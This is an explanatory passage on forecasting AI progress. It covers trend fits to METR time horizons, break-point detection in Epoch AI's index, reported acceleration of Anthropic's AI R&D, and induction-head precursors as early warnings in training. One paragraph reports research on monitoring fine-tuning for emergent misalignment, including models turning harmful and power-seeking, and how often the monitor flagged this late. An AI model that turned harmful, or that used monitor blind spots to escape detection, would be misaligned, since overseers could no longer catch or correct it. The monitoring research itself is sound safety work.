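The first figure for the revised tasks uses the old measurements for models released before 2023. METR thinks the revised tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would explain some of the change between the columns. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons. But a forecaster in late 2025 still had to choose between a line fitted to all the data and a much steeper one fitted to the last two years, and the steeper line was more accurate.

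### A second sigmoid for reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. Reasoning here means the long written working that models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, learned to produce before they answer. The two parts multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Basic ability and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The idea is that basic ability grew quickly until more data and larger models became too expensive, and that reasoning then drove further progress. The fit put the inflection point for basic ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the fit was made.

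This forecast was more interesting than the plain sigmoid because it gave a reason for the bend and a date by which people could check it. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential reaches a little under 5 hours, and then levelled off. In the projection, reasoning was just past its inflection by then and basic ability had nearly finished growing, so the horizon had roughly one doubling left. That implies a ceiling of about 10 hours on the original tasks, or about 15.5 hours after adding 55% to allow for the revised tasks. Mythos Preview had already reached roughly that level in May, before the projected levelling-off, and METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This forecast therefore looks wrong too, although the evidence against it is weaker than for the plain sigmoid.

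The forecast was conditional on no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, so someone could defend the model by saying that one occurred. But if a new sigmoid can be added after each burst of progress, the model can fit any amount of growth. It can then predict a plateau only if forecasters already know that the last breakthrough has happened.

Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version of the model, in which several equally steep sigmoids multiply together and reach their inflections one after another. Growth is exponential at first, slows as each sigmoid levels off, and stops after the last inflection, so the curve can only get shallower on a logarithmic axis. This version cannot produce METR's shortening doubling times. The fitted model can produce them because it switches the reasoning part on when reasoning models appear.

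The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible and describes its aim as showing how fragile the existing forecasts are. It acknowledges that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone" and treats whether another breakthrough was coming as a question for domain knowledge. The later measurements count against both fitted curves but not against the paper's statement about the limits of the data, since the 15 points could not have ruled out a levelling-off in 2026.

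### Finding a break in 2024

The speed-up had already happened when analysts went looking for it. Epoch AI examined its index from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17 points. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

score = a + bt + c × max(t − T, 0)

The last term is zero before the date T, so the score rises by b points a year before the break and b + c points a year after it. Once T is fixed, ordinary least squares gives the other constants. Epoch tried 5,000 values of T, none in the first or last tenth of the period, and kept the one with the smallest squared error. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with the index rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after.

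Two joined lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch also checked whether the improvement justified the extra constants. It used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each constant to a measure of the error, so lower scores are better. AIC's penalty is 2 per constant, while BIC's is the natural logarithm of the number of points, which is about 2.8 here.

| Model | AIC | BIC |
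|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines with a break | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The break does better on both measures. Epoch converts the differences into evidence ratios of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. The ratios are probably a little too high, because searching through 5,000 dates gives more chances to fit noise than fitting one ordinary constant. Epoch also compared the break only with a straight line, not with a gradually steepening curve, so the test is stronger evidence for a speed-up than for a sudden one.

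To test how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting points. The fit with a break scored better than the straight line on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. A similar exercise on the full dataset gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the break. The interval for the date spans 17 months, even though the data extend 20 months past the best-fit date.

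### Why the date moves

Different analyses have put the change at different times.

| Analysis | Date of the change | Pace after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, data from 2023 on | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| The same, with earlier models added | Mid-2024 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |
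| Epoch AI, reasoning models against others | September 2024 | About 2.3 |

The last row comes from an analysis Epoch published in September 2026. Epoch sorted record-setting models by whether they were trained to reason and fitted a separate line to each group, rather than searching for a date when the trend changed. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since o1-preview and o1-mini appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the others.

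September 2024 is outside the earlier search's 90% interval, which ended in August. Most of the difference probably arises because the earlier method required its two lines to meet, so the index could change slope but could not jump. The later analysis allowed a jump and found one on 12 September 2024, when the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6.

The steeper line, extended backwards, crosses the shallower one in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A method that fits a continuous curve has to start the steep section early to reach the higher level in time. An April date from such a method is therefore compatible with a jump in September, and is weak evidence that anything happened in April.

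The result also depends on how the models are grouped. Several non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set records between April and September 2024. Searching for a break by date puts some of them in the fast period, while splitting models by type puts them all on the slow line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the rival shapes by how well they predicted later data. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the errors on models released up to six months later, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. It did this for four measures of progress: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

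Across the first three measures, the split between reasoning and other models did best overall. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, possibly because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

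The winning method combined extrapolation with information from outside the curve, namely which models developers had trained to reason. It also needed several reasoning models to estimate their slope, so no one could have fitted the second line in August 2024, when it had no points.

A more recent benchmark shows that a break can depend on what is plotted on the vertical axis. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design machine-learning experiments. One measure was how much less computing a model needed than a human expert to reach the same result. This advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. A second measure, based only on the quality of the final result, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both measures came from runs of the same models on the same eight tasks.

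### How long a speed-up goes unnoticed

When progress speeds up, the new trend starts out very close to the old one. Epoch's two slopes put the faster line only 1.8 points above the slower one three months after April 2024, while the 90% interval for GPT-4o's score alone was about 13 points wide. After a year the gap was 7 points, which is much easier to see.

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" used simulations to estimate the delay in detecting an acceleration. They generated artificial models whose capabilities rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then rose faster. Each model was tested on a random quarter of 30 artificial benchmarks. The detection method used only the benchmark scores to estimate capabilities, then fitted two lines with a break to those estimates. It counted an acceleration as detected once the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold.

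With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress about three months after it happened. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times its base level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that sped up mattered less, and detection was 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

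Three months is probably optimistic for the real world. An example in the paper has 600 models spread over ten years, following one trend with tidy random noise and a single clean break. Real developers release models at irregular intervals, and a record can stand for months. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, predicted a score of 164.5 by 13 August, but no model released by then had beaten Fable 5's 162.5. That score was well within the forecast's 90% interval, and the shortfall could have meant a slowdown or just a gap between releases.

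The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the method never missed a doubling, a 38% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 23% of its alarms were real. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggest that more careful statistical methods might do better.

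A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays or prevents real detections. On the real data, the method estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the threshold of 2, so it did not detect the 2024 acceleration even with more than a year of data on later models.

A forecast made at the time would also have missed the speed-up. The Rosetta Stone paper extended the trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. The researchers chose that date to be as unfavourable as possible, since the first reasoning models came out that month. But a warning would be most useful just before a break, and the earlier data points did not provide one.

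Progress seems to have sped up again. For its report of 5 November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data over 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the comparison period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own benchmark index. The comparison period began in March 2024 and already includes most of the earlier speed-up, so this would be a further speed-up.

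METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the change look larger than it is.

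Few people had forecast a change of this size. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimates grew as more models came in. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

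Much of the delay in finding the speed-up arose because some models were not public. thezvi notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, and with these included, the line became about twice as steep from around October 2025. A single straight line still fitted Epoch's index, which covers public models from many companies, from September 2024 to June 2026.

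## Induction heads: forecasting from the loss curve and from inside the network

Researchers can train a small network dozens of times from different seeds and check a forecast on every run, which forecasters of AI progress can't do. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe did this for the ability to repeat a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Language models acquire this ability abruptly, and researchers know which parts of the network produce it, so Howe could compare a warning from the loss curve with one from inside the network.

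The horizontal axis in these experiments is the number of training steps within one run. The network's size stays fixed, unlike in the fine-tuning forecasts for stronger models. Lead time is the number of steps between the warning and when the ability appears.

### How an induction head works

A transformer contains many attention heads. At each token, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and passes on information from those with the largest weights. An induction head uses this to copy from earlier text. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", the head gives a large weight to the word that followed "Ada" last time, which makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction. This works even for random pairs of tokens.

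Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* why an induction head needs help from an earlier layer. The weight a head gives to a token depends only on information stored at that token and at the current one. At first, nothing stored at "Lovelace" shows that "Ada" came before it. A previous-token head adds this by copying information about each token to the position after it. The induction head can then find the position that follows "Ada". A one-layer network has no earlier layer to do this copying, so it never forms induction heads.

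In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models got much better at using earlier text. Loss was lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The overall loss curve also had a small bump during this period, but flattened steadily everywhere else.

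Removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model needs it then, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it does not show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the network's design to give each head direct access to information about the previous token. One-layer networks then acquired the ability, and deeper networks acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the previous-token step normally delays the rest of the process, so it is sensible to monitor that step.

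### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which sequences often repeated earlier material. The distance between repeats varied, so a network could not succeed by always copying from a fixed number of places back.

The test measured how much better a network predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. A network counted as having acquired the ability once this advantage reached 2 nats at two checks in a row, meaning it typically gave the right token about seven times as much probability as it had the first time.

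Howe also trained 15 networks in which the ability could not form. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. An alarm that goes off in every run never misses an event, so these runs are essential for checking whether a warning system gives false alarms.

The 30 ordinary networks acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table shows how well three signals predicted when.

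| Signal | Rank correlation with arrival time | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | No useful forecast |

The first alarm went off when the previous-token score in the network's first layer reached 0.10, roughly when a head was giving a tenth of its attention to the preceding token. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the alarms went off in exactly the order that the networks acquired the ability.

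The loss threshold ranked the runs just as well, even though its median warning was only 50 steps and at least one alarm came 25 steps late. An alarm that always sounded at the moment of arrival would have a perfect correlation but give no warning. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, and says this was a mistake.

The loss gives so little warning because its sharp drop occurs as the induction head forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracked 19 quantities inside a minimal network during training and found that the head's formation drove the drop.

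Attention can change well before the loss drops. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer network to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers rose noticeably. Artificially strengthening this attention shortened the plateau, and weakening it made the plateau longer.

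The last row of the table matters most for curve fitting because it covers the only one of the three signals that comes from the copying ability's own curve. Copying improved slightly before it jumped, but this early improvement contained practically no information about when the jump would come.

The result for the loss is less conclusive. Howe chose the threshold with hindsight, which favoured the loss, but a fixed threshold ignores the shape of the curve. The experiment does not show how well a fitted formula, such as a smoothly broken power law, would have done.

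### How much the settings already determine

Someone who knows the training settings can forecast the arrival of induction heads before the run has even started. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of steps is approximately

steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the batch size (the number of text sequences the network processes at each step) and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces this to about 2,170 steps, although the network then needs about 55% more text in total.

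The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the actual arrival times across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each and found little variation between seeds.

For Howe's 30 runs, such a formula gives the same answer every time. A forecaster who had seen only the range of arrival times could have guessed step 6,525 for every run and been off by at most 875 steps, or about 13%. Forecasts from the precursor were much closer. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval that should contain the arrival time 90% of the time. It was 300 steps wide, compared with 1,750 for the full range, and it contained the arrival times of all 15 remaining runs.

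This method meets the standard for locating a bend, but it uses a measurement from inside the network, so it doesn't rely purely on extrapolation.

### Blind tests on new settings

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. According to the rule, the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. A later test instead multiplied the alarm's step number by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the two ends of the predicted interval.

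| What changed | Rule | Arrivals inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | Fixed number of steps | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | Fixed number of steps | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | Multiple of the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

There were no false alarms in the blocked runs that accompanied these tests.

The second rule was needed because the first one fails when the pace of learning changes. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, the gap between alarm and arrival became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, so the fixed rule's interval would end over 1,000 steps too early. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

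Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability's arrival, with a range from 74% to 90%. The multiplying rule covers that whole range, so it is reliable but imprecise. If the alarm sounds at step 5,500, the predicted interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, which is almost as wide as the spread of arrival times in the original 30 runs. The rule is therefore most useful when the forecaster does not know how quickly a new configuration learns. Nobody has explained why the alarm comes at about 84%.

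### A language built to cause false alarms

The precursor gave no false alarms in the original blocked runs, but this was partly luck. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the language without repetition and cause some. They did not form, because each token in that language depended only on the one before it, so looking further back than the current token did not help a network predict the next one.

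Howe therefore built another language in which the previous token also affected what came next, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not anything was repeated. In 10 runs where the copying ability could not form, the precursor raised a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Early improvement in copying also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs.

Requiring both signals at the same check solved the problem. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs where the ability arrived, the order of the alarms matched the order of arrival exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified this combination before the test. Early copying could not predict the timing by itself in the original language, but here it helped show what the previous-token head was for.

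Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm for each language gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. This is encouraging, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of about 9% would still do this one time in twenty. A different language could also expose a weakness that these two did not. Two earlier attempts to create a misleading language failed, one because the networks could not learn it and the other because the language was so rich that copying did not develop within the training budget.

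Forecasts of grokking failed in similar ways. Grokking is when a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In 466 such runs, Howe found that a forecaster combining several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs like those it was built from. The forecaster stopped working when changes to the training procedure altered how the signals related to the outcome. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up test showed it was mostly detecting the experimental changes. In one group of runs, no method gave a useful warning with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

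Howe writes that earlier research had never scored warning signals as forecasts. That is a little too strong, since *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) had already set out a test for grokking with explicit thresholds, false-positive rates and lead times. Such tests are still rare, though, and a lead time means little without the false-positive rate.

### Warning signals in larger models

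The main experiments used tiny networks, but Howe also examined saved checkpoints of the larger Pythia models and of two generations of OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In all of them, the previous-token head again appeared before the copying ability. One OLMo model had the head after 1 billion tokens but showed no copying ability. By the next checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, it had both. Because the checkpoints are so far apart, Howe could confirm the order but not measure how far in advance the head appears.

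Results also depend on how researchers measure the precursor. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked three models with about a billion active parameters at ten checkpoints each. In one OLMo model, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but the number of previous-token heads did not reach 30 until 117 billion. A warning based on that count would have come far too late. This doesn't contradict Howe, who looked for the single strongest head.

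Xu also found a signal with a longer lead, based on how varied a head's output is. In one Pythia head, this signal rose tenfold by about 0.5 billion tokens, while the head did not qualify as an induction head until 6.3 billion. But the signal also rises in heads that develop other functions. It can show that a head is specializing but not which function it will develop, so it could produce many false alarms.

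Conversely, a monitor can make few errors but give little advance warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. They measured how the activity inside four models shifted along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On new datasets, the monitor missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. But of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four in advance, 16 at the checkpoint where they became dangerous, and four late. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a lightweight way to decide when to run fuller tests.

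For most abilities, nobody knows of a precursor to monitor. Induction heads are unusual because researchers had already worked out the mechanism, including the part that forms first. Large laboratories also tend to train only one full-size model, without the repeated runs and blocked runs that Howe used to set and check the alarm. Howe suggests that laboratories build a library of blocked runs, but each new ability would still need its own precursor.

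### Random timing across seeds

All 30 of Howe's ordinary networks learned to copy, and the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Models vary much more in when, or whether, they learn other abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to complete the second copy of a string. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while others of the same size learned it at widely varying points in training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

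In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump coincided with changes in a few attention heads, including a previous-token head and a copying head. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so it had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

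These patterns are sparse, so the head has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many. That appears to be hard to learn gradually, especially in long texts. On one artificial task, networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps when each state in the sequence had 512 cells. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right cells, the networks started learning almost immediately.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula, unlike these random arrival times, implies that the settings almost completely determine the timing. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. Aoyama and colleagues dated the formation of the attention pattern on random sequences, whereas Baherwani and colleagues dated the first correct answer to a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task could have different arrival times, so an average over many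 prompts would probably rise less abruptly. A basic component may therefore form at a predictable time even if the abilities that depend on it do not.

The ten-seed Pythia models are a poor test of Howe's precursor. The Pythia models that Howe examined went from almost no copying ability to a strong one between steps 512 and 1,000, and the ten-seed models have no checkpoints between those steps. Differences of a few dozen steps between seeds would not be visible.

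Seeds also affect curves that plot performance against model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 networks at each size on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. The share of networks in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. But a curve with only one network per size can jump where a successful network follows a failed one. The paper found that the same task could produce a smooth curve with one seed and a sudden rise with another.

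Language models showed the same split. The researchers made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, replaced the top part of each with random values, and retrained them on text that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies learned to give valid answers, while others still scored near zero. When the researchers did the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all the copies scored around or above the level of guessing.

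Suppose a laboratory trains one network at each of five sizes and makes a forecast from that single curve, and that the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

Even for someone who knew all the success rates, the best prediction would be that the curve jumps at size 3, and it would be right less than a third of the time. Fitting a better formula to the earlier points would not help, because the outcome at the next size depends on a seed the laboratory has not used yet. Reusing the same seed number would not help either, because it produces unrelated starting states in networks of different sizes.

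Several runs at each size would give the forecaster much more information. With ten runs at size 1, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and a success would show that the ability can be learned long before a typical run learns it. The forecaster could then track how the success rate rises with size and estimate the probability of success at the next size. As with detecting a break early, though, running extra seeds is practical only for small models.

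A forecast within one run has an advantage here, because the seed has already begun to affect the network. In Howe's experiment, a network that would learn copying late also formed its previous-token head late, so a measurement on that network could distinguish it from the others. A laboratory can use smaller models to estimate how likely its next large run is to succeed, but it can detect the seed's effect on that run only after training has started, and only if it knows what to measure.
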